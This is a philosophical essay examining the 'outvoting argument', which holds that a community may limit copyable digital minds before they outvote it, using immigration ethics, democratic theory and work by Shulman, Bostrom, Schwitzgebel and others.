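# Fear of being outvoted by copyable digital minds as a reason to limit them

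## The argument and the ideas it depends on

A digital mind, such as an AI system or an emulation of a human brain, is a mind that runs on computer hardware and might matter morally for its own sake. Nobody knows whether any exist yet, and no AI system votes today. But anyone with enough hardware can copy software quickly, and democracies settle disputes by counting people, so philosophers and lawyers have begun to ask what would happen to elections if digital minds could vote. One response, the outvoting argument, is that a community may limit such minds in advance because they could soon outvote its present members. People have long used versions of this argument against human newcomers, so there is a good deal of evidence to test it against.

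In a hypothetical state where four million people vote, a company owns a digital mind that reasons as well as an adult, has feelings and holds political opinions. The state gives the vote to every resident who fits that description. In September the company rents more computers and starts a million copies, which register to vote. In November nearly all of them vote for a candidate who has promised the company a tax cut. The candidate would have lost by 300,000 votes without the copies, but wins by almost 700,000 with no ballot stuffing. *Strange Intelligence* (Schwitzgebel 2026) includes a very similar case, in which a wealthy AI person makes a million duplicates just in time for them to register.

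The million copies in the story have a claim to vote only if the company's mind has moral standing, meaning that its interests count for its own sake and not just for what they are worth to somebody else. Without moral standing, the copies are just campaign equipment. Current law treats AI systems roughly that way. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (Alexander and Caviola, AI Frontiers, 2026) points out that they are not legal persons in the United States, and a writer in The Fulcrum reads the US Constitution as forbidding officials to count any vote that a human did not explicitly cast. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) still describes digital minds as largely hypothetical.

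### Copies, members and the right to exclude

A copy is a new running instance of an existing digital mind, identical or nearly identical to it at the start. A human takes nine months to be born and many more years to reach voting age, but a copy of an adult mind is an adult immediately. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) think population changes that take humans several centuries could therefore happen within a fraction of one lifetime, as long as there is hardware to run the copies.

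They also admit in a footnote that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice. If the company's million copies are all one person, "one person, one vote" gives them a single vote between them, and the problem disappears. But they seem unlikely to remain one person for long, because copies diverge. In Schwitzgebel's example, one duplicate goes to work as a scientist while the other stays at home with a newborn, and before long they are as different as two sisters. He argues that if the original deserves rights, the duplicate seemingly deserves similar ones. Counting minds is also difficult. Shiller notes that one model on one cluster of processors might play a hundred different virtual friends, and someone would have to decide whether that makes one mind or a hundred before assigning votes.

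The demos is the set of people entitled to take part in a community's collective decisions. Democratic theorists disagree about who belongs in it. Some include everyone whose interests the decisions affect, and others include everyone who has to live under the laws. Neither test depends on biology, so a digital mind could pass both. But a decision to dam a river affects the river, and nobody proposes giving rivers a vote, so theorists need to add a further condition, such as consciousness or the ability to understand a law and see it as binding. Much of the disagreement about digital voters is about that further condition.

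Self-determination is a community's claim to decide its own affairs without outside control. The right to exclude is a community's claimed right to refuse newcomers entry, membership or both. Several philosophers of immigration derive the right to exclude from self-determination, arguing that a people who cannot choose their fellow members do not fully govern themselves. Their critics accept self-determination but deny that it implies a right to exclude. The outvoting argument works only if self-determination does imply this right, at least when the newcomers are numerous enough to take over.

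### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The members of a political community have a right to govern themselves.
2. Digital minds with full moral standing would have a claim to vote in the community where they live.
3. Copying could quickly make those minds a majority of the voters.
4. The present members would then no longer control the community's decisions.
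5. So the community may limit digital minds before this happens.

Premise 2 makes this argument uncomfortable to defend. Someone who thinks digital minds have no claim to vote can deny them the vote without appealing to self-determination. The argument is needed only if digital minds do have a claim, and its defenders must then say that the community should override that claim or prevent any digital mind from ever having it.

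Hardly anyone rejects premise 1 as it stands, but the meaning of "the members" is unclear. Births and deaths replace a country's whole electorate in about a century, and nobody thinks self-government has ended when the last of the old voters dies. If the right to self-government belongs to a community that persists while its members change, it is not obvious why new digital members would violate it. The philosophy of immigration is relevant here, as is the question of whether a copied mind is more like an immigrant or someone born into the community.

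For premise 2, Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine an AI called Emma, whose mind resembles an ordinary adult's. Legal and economic rules shape her life, but she cannot vote, own property or enter contracts of her own accord. The company behind her also stops her from developing political views, to avoid annoying its users. They argue that she would appear to have much the same interest in political participation as a human in her position. *Artificial Persons* (2026) goes further. It uses the political philosopher John Rawls's account of a person as someone with a sense of justice and a conception of the good, and argues that an AI system could in principle have both, and so be a person, without being sentient.

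Uncertainty about whether AI systems are persons could also lead a society to give them the vote. In *Debatable AI Persons*, Schwitzgebel considers systems that are 15% likely to be persons and 85% likely to be ordinary artefacts. A society that gave them full rights as a precaution would have to offer them a path to citizenship and the vote, even though they are probably not persons.

One objection to premise 2 is that a being can have full moral standing without having a vote, as children do. The LessWrong essay *personhood for digital minds is good* proposes letting digital minds trade, own property and be sued, much as corporations can, and leaving voting for later. It argues that digital suffrage might even improve policy, since the typical voter knows little compared with an AI, but says there are no tools yet for stopping copied minds from flooding a vote. The comparison with corporations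 seems weak for a mind like Emma's, because a corporation's shareholders can vote as individuals, but nobody else can cast Emma's vote for her. Schwitzgebel remarks that a copy without citizenship or a vote is not fully equal to an original who has both. Court rulings and treaties on newcomers' votes also bear on this premise, although they can only show which delays and exclusions legal systems have accepted, some of them unjust.

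Premise 3 is mostly arithmetic. Schwitzgebel points out that if each mind were duplicated just once a year, their number could grow a thousandfold in a decade. Shiller thinks there could be billions of digital minds by 2050, though his estimate is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. The number with a serious claim to vote could be far smaller, because Shiller defines digital minds by observable traits, such as stable goals and a coherent personality, and deliberately leaves open which of them matter morally. In his median case, most are virtual friends, personal secretaries and game characters.

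Premise 4 depends on how the newcomers vote. Even a majority controls nothing if it splits evenly between the existing parties, but a voting bloc, a group of voters who reliably vote the same way, can control a great deal while still a minority. In the imagined state, the company's copies were only a fifth of the electorate, and they chose the winner. Copies start life with the same opinions, which makes a bloc more likely than among immigrants, but nobody knows how long they would keep agreeing. Voting theory can be used to calculate how large a bloc has to be. Studies of elections record how human newcomers have voted, and histories of settlement record what happened when governments moved people to gain control of a place. Surveys of people who fear losing their majority are weaker evidence here because they measure that fear rather than any actual loss.

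Most of the moral dispute is about the step to the conclusion. Shulman and Bostrom offer a useful test for this step: would people accept the same limit on humans who had the same powers? If humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, or could duplicate themselves at will, societies would surely restrict the reactor and change their constitutions so that elections did not go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". One such change would make the creator share a single vote with all the copies. If these rules would be fair to humans, similar rules may be fair to digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom also warn that people have used arguments for privileging their own kind to justify oppressing many human groups, and they ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. Their test helps here because it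 rules out limits based only on what a mind is made of but can permit limits based on the power to copy.

### Bostrom and Shulman's dilemma

In a later list of tentative propositions, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) write that once it is possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. Suppose that every person has an equal vote, that digital minds count as persons, and that anyone may make as many of them as they can pay for, with whatever opinions the maker chooses. Then a vote costs roughly as much as running a mind until polling day, the side that buys the most votes wins the election, and equal voting no longer serves its purpose.

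Some years earlier, the legal scholar Calo posed a similar puzzle, the "Copy or Vote Paradox", in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015). An artificial intelligence announces that it is self-aware, and no one can show otherwise. It has read *Skinner v. Oklahoma*, in which the US Supreme Court described procreation as a basic civil right, and it claims the right to copy itself because it can reproduce in no other way. The copies ask to count towards representation in Congress and eventually demand the vote. Calo asks which right the law should take away. He doubted that such machines were coming and used the example mainly to show how badly people underrate the problems they would bring. Either choice in his version would deprive the digital mind of a right, whereas regulation in Bostrom and Shulman's version may burden only a manufacturer.

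Neither version settles which side should yield, and neither depends on self-determination. A community with no special claim to keep its present membership would still face the choice, because its election results would reflect only spending. Bostrom and Shulman also give reasons for regulating creation that are unrelated to voting. A universal basic income could not survive if anyone could create new claimants, and a firm that lacks a parent's sympathy for a child might make minds whose lives go badly. So a person could accept limits on creation and still reject the outvoting argument.

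In their earlier paper, Shulman and Bostrom suggest a possible way around this, which is to create a supermajority of contented digital minds that want to uphold an arrangement protecting humans. Everybody would then have an equal vote, and the humans would be safe. But this works only if someone controls which dispositions makers may build into new minds, and that already means regulating their creation. It also means deliberately creating a voting bloc, and Shulman and Bostrom themselves ask whether engineering minds to consent is objectionable.

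### A new majority or manufactured votes

People who worry about being outvoted by digital minds may have either of two quite different things in mind.

One fear is that digital minds could, without anyone planning it, become a majority that wants different things from humans and sincerely votes accordingly. Shulman and Bostrom observe that ordinary democratic principles would entitle an enormous digital supermajority to political control, including control over property rights and welfare payments.

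The other fear is that someone will manufacture votes by making digital minds. Bryson (2026) argues in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy* that anything people can manufacture and quickly replicate would become "just a vector of power for capital" if the law gave it responsibility. Alexander and Caviola worry that a single company could create very large numbers of digital persons with the right to vote, and so concentrate power in itself or in an AI hive mind. The copies here are sponsored newcomers, meaning newcomers whom someone brings in or creates expecting to gain power from their votes or numbers.

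If digital copies only carry out their maker's wishes, one voter has in effect voted a million times. This already violates the principle of one person, one vote, so objecting to it doesn't require a right to exclude. But if digital minds form a sincere new majority, the same principle requires counting their votes equally, and only something like self-determination could justify holding them back. Evidence about manufactured votes therefore does little to support limits on a sincere majority, although writers easily conflate the two cases.

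Bryson's position shows how different the two worries are. She holds that nobody can build an artefact that is a human's peer, so in her view premise 2 is false and refusing machines the vote wrongs no one. She therefore fears the machines' owners, not a majority of sincere digital voters. Someone who thinks Emma is possible can share that fear but cannot dismiss Emma's claim on Bryson's grounds. Real cases might also change over time, if copies were made with their maker's politics and came to hold their own views over the years.

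### Creation, copying and the vote

The conclusion says that a community may "limit" digital minds, and this could mean three things with very different costs.

A limit on creation bans people from making certain kinds of digital mind or requires them to get permission first. It mainly restricts the people who want to make such minds, and a mind that is never made cannot object.

A limit on copying allows some digital minds to exist but restricts how many instances may run or how fast new ones may start. Such a limit costs a company money when the company does the copying, but when a digital mind copies itself, as in Calo's example, the limit restricts something close to the right to have children. Bostrom and Shulman think that easy copying may justify different reproduction rules for digital minds than for otherwise equivalent biological ones.

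A limit on the vote lets the minds exist and multiply but excludes them from the electorate, temporarily or permanently. It is the hardest limit to reconcile with premise 2 because it applies to minds that already live under the community's laws. Bostrom and Shulman mention a narrow form, in which copies made by illegal mass-replication have less political power than similar minds with a lawful origin. This removes the incentive to make such copies, but it penalizes them for an offence their maker committed. Alexander and Caviola think a ban only on AI voting would address the worry about copied voters better than exclusion laws, which are US state laws that deny AI systems legal personhood in advance.

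A milder limit is to delay the right to vote. Schwitzgebel considers a seven-year wait, typical for immigrants seeking citizenship, but thinks this could still lead to political chaos after a few election cycles. He also points out that headcounts affect more than votes. A wealthy AI person could make a million duplicates the day before a census, and where legislative seats are allocated by census, the district could gain representation even if none of the copies voted.

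## Philosophical arguments for excluding newcomers who would change who governs

Philosophers developed the right to exclude with human migrants in mind, and much of what they say about it concerns wages, welfare budgets and national culture. A smaller part concerns political control, because newcomers eventually vote and their votes change who governs. A community that worries about this might want to protect its present members' control over decisions, whatever they decide; particular policies, such as a public health service or an official language; or the institutions that make self-rule possible, such as free speech and fair elections. The main arguments differ in which of these they defend, and therefore in what they would allow a community to do to digital minds.

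### Freedom of association

Wellman (2008), in *Immigration and freedom of association*, argues that legitimate states may turn away immigrants because freedom to associate includes freedom to refuse. People may reject a suitor, and those who worship together need not let a stranger join them. Wellman thinks states have this freedom too. Nobody believes it would be permissible to force Canada into the North American Free Trade Agreement or Slovenia into the European Union, and he argues that we can't explain this unless legitimate states may decline to associate with others. If a state may turn away other states, he concludes, it may also turn away individual foreigners. Strong enough reasons can override this right, just as the law may force an all-white golf club to admit black members, but a state does not have to show that immigrants would harm its culture in order to exclude them.

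One objection is that citizenship is nothing like marriage, since most citizens will never meet a given immigrant and it is hard to see what they lose by sharing a country with one more. Wellman answers that newcomers gain a say over the group's future. An immigrant can vote, for example, on the taxes of people they never meet. Because a group's members can change, he thinks an important part of its self-determination is "having control over what the 'self' is".

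Wellman's argument is close to the outvoting argument but much broader, because it doesn't depend on how many newcomers there are or how they would vote. Even a single digital mind that agreed with its neighbours about everything would gain a say in the community's decisions, so the community could refuse it. Anyone who relies on Wellman therefore doesn't need premise 3, the claim that copying could quickly produce a majority.

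Vinx (2015), in *Does Freedom of Association Justify Restrictions on Immigration?*, argues that a right of states to exclude immigrants can't be derived from the freedom of association of individual citizens. A church's right to turn people away comes from each member's freedom to choose whom to worship with, and that freedom also lets the members expel an existing member for any reason. If a state's right to exclude came from its citizens in the same way, a majority could expel fellow citizens for any reason, and states clearly have no such right.

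The right could instead belong to the state as a public body, like the right to pass laws. When Slovenia joins the EU, Slovenes who voted against joining have to accept it anyway. So citizens have no individual right to choose their fellow citizens, and Slovenia could be entitled to stay out of the EU without being entitled to turn away each person who wants to live there. Wellman says that anyone who treats states differently from clubs and churches must explain why. Vinx's point about expulsion seems good.

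Sarah Fine objected in 2010 that freedom of association concerns membership, whereas a border keeps people off land. A golf club can refuse to make someone a member, but it can't stop them from living in the same town. It would need some right over the town to do that, and freedom of association doesn't provide one.

Defenders of exclusion can reply that in a democracy, residence leads to membership. Miller, in *Controlling Immigration in the Name of Self-Determination*, notes that people on all sides of the debate think democracies must offer citizenship to permanent residents, as Walzer argued in his work on guest workers. If they are right, a community can control its membership only by controlling who settles. This explains why a state would want a right to control settlement, but doesn't show that it has one. Miller says that jurisdiction over a territory does not entail a right to control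 admission to it, and that a further argument is needed.

Fine's objection is, if anything, stronger for digital minds, because a server takes up little room and may be in another country. Freedom of association might justify refusing membership to a digital mind, but a community that used it to stop anyone creating such a mind would be claiming control over more than its own membership.

### Democratic self-determination

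Miller bases his own argument on what a group needs to be self-determining, rather than on a right to refuse company. He gives four conditions. The group's members must broadly agree on who belongs, make decisions in a way that even the losers can identify with, and share some basic aims. The group must also have continuity over time, and his case for controlling immigration rests mainly on this condition.

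Miller compares a group's interest in self-determination to a person's. Suppose someone offers to reprogramme you painlessly overnight, so that you wake up with new beliefs and values but just as many options to choose between. He thinks most people would refuse, because they value the self-determination of the person they are now. Similarly, he argues, if a group votes for a high-speed railway that takes ten years to build, largely the same people should pay for it and ride on it.

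Immigration can disturb this continuity, but only if the immigrants differ from the people they join. Miller says it would be "largely immaterial" if they were carbon copies of the existing population in class, religion and every other politically relevant respect. He means this figuratively, but it applies well to actual copies. If somebody copied each of the four million voters in the imagined state once, the electorate would double but each candidate's share of the vote would stay the same, at least at first. A million copies of one mind would change the result, so on Miller's account a community should worry more about whose minds are copied than about how many copies there are.

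Miller also argues that newcomers can matter without being a majority. Even before they vote, they give the state new duties, such as protecting them against discrimination. Later, they may decide a close vote. His example is the 1995 referendum on independence for Quebec, which failed by 54,288 votes, just over 1% of the total. Jacques Parizeau, who led the Parti Québécois, blamed "ethnic votes". Miller supposes for the sake of argument that Parizeau was right and that most French speakers wanted independence. In that case, he argues, French speakers would have had a reason to limit immigration beforehand.

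The example is uncomfortable because Miller takes Parizeau to have meant indigenous groups as well as immigrants, and indigenous people were not newcomers to Quebec. So people can easily come to fear a swing bloc made up of those who have been there longest. Miller concedes that Quebec was never going to be a model of self-determination, and asks readers instead to imagine a new bloc of voters upsetting a carefully built compromise.

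Miller concludes that a group has good reason not to take in people whose votes would overturn its earlier decisions. This is a reason to protect policies, and it needs qualifying, because overturning earlier decisions is a large part of what elections are for. A community can reasonably want to finish a half-built railway before a new electorate votes on it, but not to have a railway policy that no future electorate may change. Miller's argument therefore seems to support slowing the admission of newcomers more than excluding them. He takes no stand on whether a state may select immigrants by their culture.

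Song puts less weight on continuity in *Justice, Collective Self-Determination, and the Ethics of Immigration Control*. She treats self-determination as a claim about who has the authority to rule. Colonised peoples made this claim against colonial governments, and kinder treatment by the same governments would not have satisfied it. In one of her examples, wealthy Americans buy up land in Vietnam and settle there. She thinks the Vietnamese government would have lost part of its sovereignty if it could not stop them.

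The Americans in this example are richer than the people they join, which makes them more like the company with its million copies than like most migrants. Gadomski, who also draws on anti-colonial struggles, thinks such differences in power are decisive. He sees self-determination as fundamentally a claim against hierarchy between groups, so he thinks it justifies exclusion only when immigration poses a genuine threat of oppression. Immigration into wealthy and powerful states rarely poses such a threat. A company that could create its own electorate might well do so, even in a wealthy state.

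Song's theory limits the right to exclude. A government may refuse people if their basic interests are safe in their home countries and refusing them protects important interests of its members. It may turn away someone who has a decent wage and wants a higher one, if it must do so to sustain its welfare programmes, but refugees have a much stronger claim to enter. An existing digital mind may have no home country. If turning it away means nobody will run it, it is more like a refugee than someone seeking a higher wage, and Song's theory would give the government little reason to refuse it.

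She also distinguishes having a right from using it well. A state that refuses people it ought to admit acts unjustly, but on her view it still has the authority to decide. Hidalgo, a critic of immigration restrictions, distinguishes a right against interference from moral permission to act. The word "may" in the conclusion of the outvoting argument could mean either. Even if self-determination means that no foreign government should overrule a country's ban on digital minds, the ban could still wrong the minds or the people who wanted to make them.

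### Whether liberalism must accept its own defeat

Christopher Freiman and Javier Hidalgo argued in 2016 that a state cannot both be liberal and restrict immigration. They consider freedom of movement comparable to other liberal freedoms, and think that generally only a threat to liberty can justify restricting a liberty. If self-determination let a state keep people out because they would change the country, the same reasoning would permit curbs on its own citizens' speech, religion and sexual choices, which also change the country. They also imagine a case in which Buddhists have more children than everyone else and gradually alter the national culture, which no liberal would consider a reason to interfere with Buddhist families.

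Joshi (2018), in *Is Liberalism Committed to Its Own Demise?*, offers two replies to Freiman and Hidalgo. One is that liberal states already restrict liberty for many reasons. They enforce property boundaries, close national parks while caribou mate, and set minimum wages that forbid people to work for less. Freiman and Hidalgo therefore need to explain why immigration restrictions are worse.

In his other reply, Joshi grants Freiman and Hidalgo's principle and argues that it can justify keeping immigrants out. He imagines a country called Liberal Democracy, with ten million people, free speech and freedom of religion. Another country, Theocracy, has two hundred million people, most of whom support executing blasphemers and punishing gay sex. Liberal Democracy is twenty times richer per head, and if it dropped its visa rules, half of Theocracy's population would move there within five years.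 Joshi supposes that the immigrants would settle in homogeneous communities and largely keep their beliefs. Since they would outnumber the original residents ten to one, they would soon vote in laws like Theocracy's. Keeping them out would protect the original residents' liberties, which is the kind of reason Freiman and Hidalgo accept.

Joshi adds that much of the damage would happen even if the immigrants never got the vote. Atheists would become wary of speaking, and women might change how they behaved in public to avoid harassment. If he is right, limiting votes alone may not protect liberal institutions from a large enough group that dislikes them.

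Weltman (2020), in *Illiberal Immigrants and Liberalism's Commitment to Its Own Demise*, replies that preserving a liberal society does not always justify excluding migrants, because the society must also weigh the migrants' liberties. Suppose thousands of Jews fleeing the Holocaust had asked a liberal society for refuge, and it had to either send them back to the Nazis or admit them and lose its liberal character while remaining decent in other ways. He thinks it would still have had a duty to admit them.

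Weltman also changes Joshi's example so that a hundred million existing citizens become illiberal. The state could take away their votes and freedom of speech, or let them vote for illiberal laws, and it would stop being liberal either way. Joshi had anticipated this sort of objection and answered that border controls need less justification than deporting long-term residents, and that governments are less likely to abuse border controls than restrictions on speech. Weltman doubts the claim about abuse, pointing out that the United States deported large numbers of people of Mexican ancestry in the 1950s, many of them US citizens.

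Joshi and Weltman disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Weltman accepts that closing the border might be the right choice in Joshi's case, but denies that being right would make it liberal. He also suggests less drastic remedies, such as dividing the immigrants among several liberal countries so that none receives enough of them to overturn its institutions. This could work for a hundred million humans, but it seems much less promising for minds that could keep copying themselves after they arrived.

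Miller answers a similar objection from Hidalgo, about a poor American citizen called Leticia. She costs the state more than she pays in tax, holds unusual cultural values, and has Mexican citizenship as well. Hidalgo asks why self-determination would justify keeping out her twin sister, who lives in Mexico, but not deporting Leticia. Miller replies that Leticia has a right to stay in the place where she has made her life. As a citizen she has also accepted burdens, possibly including military service, and the majority can't expel her just because she has become expensive. Miller thinks her sister has no such rights, because there is no general right to immigrate.

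This is a reasonable answer, but it limits what defenders of the outvoting argument can justify. A digital mind that has worked and made friends in a community for ten years has made its life there too. If it has full moral standing, it seems to have much the same protection against removal as Leticia, whereas a mind that nobody has made yet has no life there to protect.

### Control, policies and institutions

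The company's million copies can be compared with a second hypothetical million digital minds, who came into existence one at a time, for many reasons, and hold sincere and varied views. This second group values free elections, but most of its members want to cut human pensions.

A community that wanted to keep control for its own sake could exclude both groups permanently. But the same aim would have justified denying British women the vote on equal terms with men. When they gained it in 1928, they became a majority of the electorate. Men lost control in this sense, and they had no right to keep it. Wellman could answer that women already belonged to the community and lived under its laws, while foreigners seeking entry do neither. This is a fair answer about foreigners, but it doesn't justify excluding the second group of digital minds, who already live under the laws.

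If the community wanted to protect its policies, it would object only to the tax cut the company's copies voted for, not to the copies themselves. It could ask the second group to wait before voting, so that pensioners had time to make their case and adjust their plans. But after a reasonable wait, the newcomers would be entitled to vote for the cut.

Protecting institutions can justify much stricter limits, possibly including limits on creation, because voters who have abolished fair elections can't easily vote to bring them back. But this reason applies only to minds that endanger those institutions. Weltman observes that even Joshi's argument gives no reason to keep out liberal immigrants, and it would give none to exclude the second group, however large it became. The company's copies are a threat even if they have nothing against elections, because voters no longer govern themselves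 if a company can win an election by renting computers. The institutional argument is therefore strong when votes are manufactured, but weak when a sincere new majority respects its opponents' rights.

### Whether outsiders deserve a say

Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, denies that present members may decide alone whom to exclude. He argues that coercion always invades a person's autonomy, even if they still have plenty of options, because it subjects them to another's will. Democracies are supposed to reconcile coercion with autonomy by letting the people they coerce take part in the decisions. Since a border regime coerces foreigners as well as citizens, in his view foreigners are entitled to help decide how the border works, through institutions they share with citizens.

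Abizadeh argues that the demos is "in principle unbounded", so a state can't appeal to democracy to justify deciding on its own who may enter. He does not conclude that borders must be open or should disappear. Ontario and Manitoba still have a border between them, even though people cross it freely and the provinces set the rules jointly through federal institutions.

Miller replies in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010) that a border prevents people from doing one thing, which need not undermine their autonomy, and that prevention creates no right to a vote. He later adds that Oxford and Harvard turn away many people whose lives they could transform, and nobody thinks rejected applicants should help run the university. It is also unclear which of the world's possible immigrants would take part in a vote, or how many. Miller also imagines a women-only recreation club whose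 guards sometimes have to eject prurient men by force. This is plainly coercion, but it doesn't give the men a say in the club's policies.

These examples show that coercing someone once does not always entitle them to a vote, but they are less useful for deciding what a state owes to people who live under its laws permanently. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, another reply to Abizadeh, restricts the demand for democratic legitimation to people who are involuntarily and indefinitely subject to state coercion.

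Applied to digital minds, this narrower principle gives different results for different limits. A ban on creating them mainly coerces the people who want to make them, many of whom can already vote. But a digital mind running on a server under the state's laws may be unable to leave and may have no prospect of its subjection ending. It would then meet the test that Abizadeh's critic proposes, so denying it a vote looks harder to defend than keeping a foreigner out.

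Abizadeh and Miller do agree that democracy does not allow a majority simply to impose its preferences on a minority. On this view, a digital majority would owe the outnumbered humans some accommodation, which constitutional guarantees might secure without excluding anyone. That should reassure the present members a little, but less so if the new majority were large enough to amend the constitution.

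### Whether a demos may keep its present composition

Births and deaths change every demos even without immigration. Miller considers the objection that young people may reverse their parents' decisions, and that no liberal democracy would prevent this by controlling reproduction or denying young people the vote. If members must accept this from their children, it is not obvious why they may refuse it from immigrants.

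He gives two answers. The first is that a community may control one source of change even if it has to tolerate another. This is true, but it shows only that controlling immigration would not be pointless. The second is that people who grow up in a society absorb many of its beliefs from parents, friends and schools. Immigrants adapt too, but how much depends on how fast they arrive and how well integration works.

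With this second answer, Miller largely gives up the idea that a demos may keep its present composition. He defends continuity of outlook, which a community can pass on to people who are not its descendants. If it did this well enough, Miller would have little reason to object even if the children of immigrants replaced all its members. An emulation of a lifelong citizen would already have the local outlook, although a million emulations of the same citizen would still upset the balance of opinion.

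His analogy with overnight reprogramming also fits groups less well than individuals. The reprogrammed person loses their old values, but when new voters join, the existing voters keep their values and their votes and can go on arguing. They lose only a share of influence. When the company's copies registered in the imagined state, each human went from being one voter in four million to one in five million. Young people who reach voting age dilute everyone's share in the same way, and nobody has a right to prevent that.

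The analogy is better when change is very fast. An electorate that gains a new majority between elections somewhat resembles a person who wakes up with unfamiliar beliefs, because nobody has had time to persuade anybody. So the present members may have a claim to gradual change, even if they have no claim to remain the majority. This would support a limit on how fast the electorate grows, but not a permanent limit on who joins it.

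### The facts the arguments need

Philosophical argument alone can rule out a right to keep political control forever, because such a right would have allowed men to refuse women the vote. It can also show that protecting liberal institutions sometimes justifies restricting liberty. Joshi points out that if stopping one person without a visa were the only way to prevent a nuclear attack that would kill a million people, border guards should do it. Once Freiman and Hidalgo accept an exception like that, they have to specify how large a threat must be to justify restricting liberty, and a thought experiment can't measure the threat from real newcomers.

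Joshi acknowledges that his conclusion depends on whether the world resembles his story, and he does not try to find out whether it does. He stipulates that a hundred million people would move, arrive within five years and keep their beliefs. To apply the argument to digital minds, one would need to know how soon copies start to disagree, whether they would vote as a bloc, and whether a few years in the community would change their views. One would also need to know whether a narrow rule against mass copying would work, since a community that could protect its elections that way would have little excuse for a broader ban.

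A community can act to prevent a disaster without being certain it will happen. Joshi notes that states rightly restrict drunk driving because of the risk, even though many drunk drivers get home safely. But the risk from digital minds is harder to estimate, because many people have driven drunk and no digital mind has yet voted in an election.

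## Whether newly created minds resemble immigrants or children

When a state turns away an immigrant, it refuses someone who wanted to come, often for good reasons. Meijers (2022) argues in *Migrants by plane and migrants by stork* that the state owes her a justification. If a state bans the creation of a certain kind of digital mind and everyone obeys, nobody is in her position, because the banned minds never exist. Meijers makes the same point about human births. He assumes that never existing is not bad for a possible child, and infers that a migrant's interest in citizenship is much stronger than a possible child's interest in being born.

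A ban on creating digital minds therefore avoids the main complaint against border controls, though people who want to create them can still object, and so can others. Shulman and Bostrom note that people who value creating good new lives might regard a future without very happy digital minds as a catastrophe. But that would be a loss to the world in general, not to any excluded person.

None of this helps once copies are running. In the imagined state, a ban in August would have cost the company its tax cut but wronged no copies, because none existed yet. By October there are a million, and if they have full moral standing, the state acts against each one when it refuses them the vote or switches them off. Shulman and Bostrom cite a principle that Bostrom formulated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status,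 however they came into existence. On this principle, a copy that started running yesterday has the same moral status as its original.

A cap on the number of running copies could also harm minds that already exist. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to make owners often delete "obsolete" minds and run newer ones on the same hardware. Under a cap, an owner could legally start a new mind by deleting an old one, even though the old one had something to lose.

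Like Leticia, a digital mind that has made its life in a community may have some protection against removal. Weltman (2021), in *Territorial Exclusion*, describes how a state could get round such protection by seceding from the land people live on, as the other forty-nine US states might secede from Florida. With digital minds, the state might only have to redraw its border to exclude a data centre. Weltman thinks this is no more acceptable than expelling people, and he uses it to argue against closed borders. He argues that any reason good enough to justify refusing outsiders would also justify cutting off insiders.

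### The newcomer-by-birth objection

In many countries, far more people join the community by birth than by coming from outside and becoming citizens. Meijers gives rough yearly figures of 170,000 births and 35,000 new citizens from outside for the Netherlands, 750,000 and 110,000 for France, and 840,000 and 8,000 for Japan. The babies will be old enough to vote in eighteen years, so a community worried about who will govern it should apparently pay more attention to births than to immigration.

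Brezger and Cassee (2016), in *Debate*, object that the main arguments for a right to exclude immigrants also apply to newborn babies. Those arguments assume that outsiders have no claim to membership until the members grant it, and a newborn isn't a member until somebody makes it one. If Wellman is right that citizens may refuse to associate with a stranger, they can apparently also refuse to associate with a neighbour's baby. The philosopher Ryan Pevnick argues that citizens own their institutions because they built and maintained them, but a baby has done neither. Michael Blake, another defender of exclusion, argues that people may refuse new obligations, such as the duty to protect an immigrant's rights, but a baby brings the same duty. Hardly anyone thinks a state may refuse citizenship to its citizens' babies, so defenders of exclusion must either find a relevant difference or give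 up their arguments.

This objection is especially strong against the outvoting argument. If present members had a right to remain in control, a majority could refuse citizenship to the babies of a faster-growing minority.

Defenders of exclusion could say they just want to limit the total population. Meijers replies that many rich countries are trying to raise their birth rates, and compares them to a tennis club that tells one applicant its courts are full while recruiting members elsewhere. A government that subsidised the creation of digital workers, and then refused them membership because there were too many of them, would be open to the same objection.

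Blake instead appeals to the right to control one's own body. He says his argument would not let people slip birth control into a colleague's coffee to avoid new obligations, because her right matters more. But Weltman points out that this right does not require anyone to make the resulting child a citizen. It also gives the makers of digital minds little protection, since a company that starts a copy on a rented computer isn't using anybody's body.

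### Carnes's reply

Carnes (2018), in *The Right to Exclude Immigrants Does Not Imply the Right to Exclude Newcomers by Birth*, tries to answer the objection without giving up the right to exclude. He first considers statelessness. Defenders of exclusion agree that a state may not leave someone without any citizenship, which seems to protect babies. Carnes thinks this is not enough, because the state could arrange for another country to take the babies. Digital minds would be even easier to send abroad, since they could move over a network.

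Carnes's own answer is that the state's right to exclude is only presumptive, so a weightier right can override it. He borrows Blake's point that a state that refuses immigrants of one race also treats its own citizens of that race as inferior, so a policy aimed at outsiders can wrong members. Carnes thinks excluding newborns also wrongs members, because it wrongs the parents. Raising a family is central to many people's idea of a good life, and one more child usually places a fairly small burden on everyone else. Excluding a baby against the parents' wishes seriously harms them, and their right to raise a family overrides the state's right to exclude. Usually no citizen has such a strong interest in an immigrant's admission, so the state may still refuse immigrants.

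Carnes admits that if the parents consent and another country takes the baby, his argument gives the state no reason to keep it. He compares this case to international adoption, which people don't generally consider unjust, and argues that children have a right to adequate care but not to care from particular people.

Meijers finds this hard to accept. He imagines two babies born in equivalent circumstances, one wanted by its parents and the other not. On Carnes's account, only the wanted baby has a claim to citizenship where it was born. Meijers suspects that international adoption seems acceptable partly because states insist on high standards for it, and insisting on them makes sense only if states already owe the child something. He also worries about children for whom nobody can find a home abroad. He still thinks Carnes has found a real difference between newborns and immigrants, but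 he objects that the account makes a child's citizenship depend on what the parents want.

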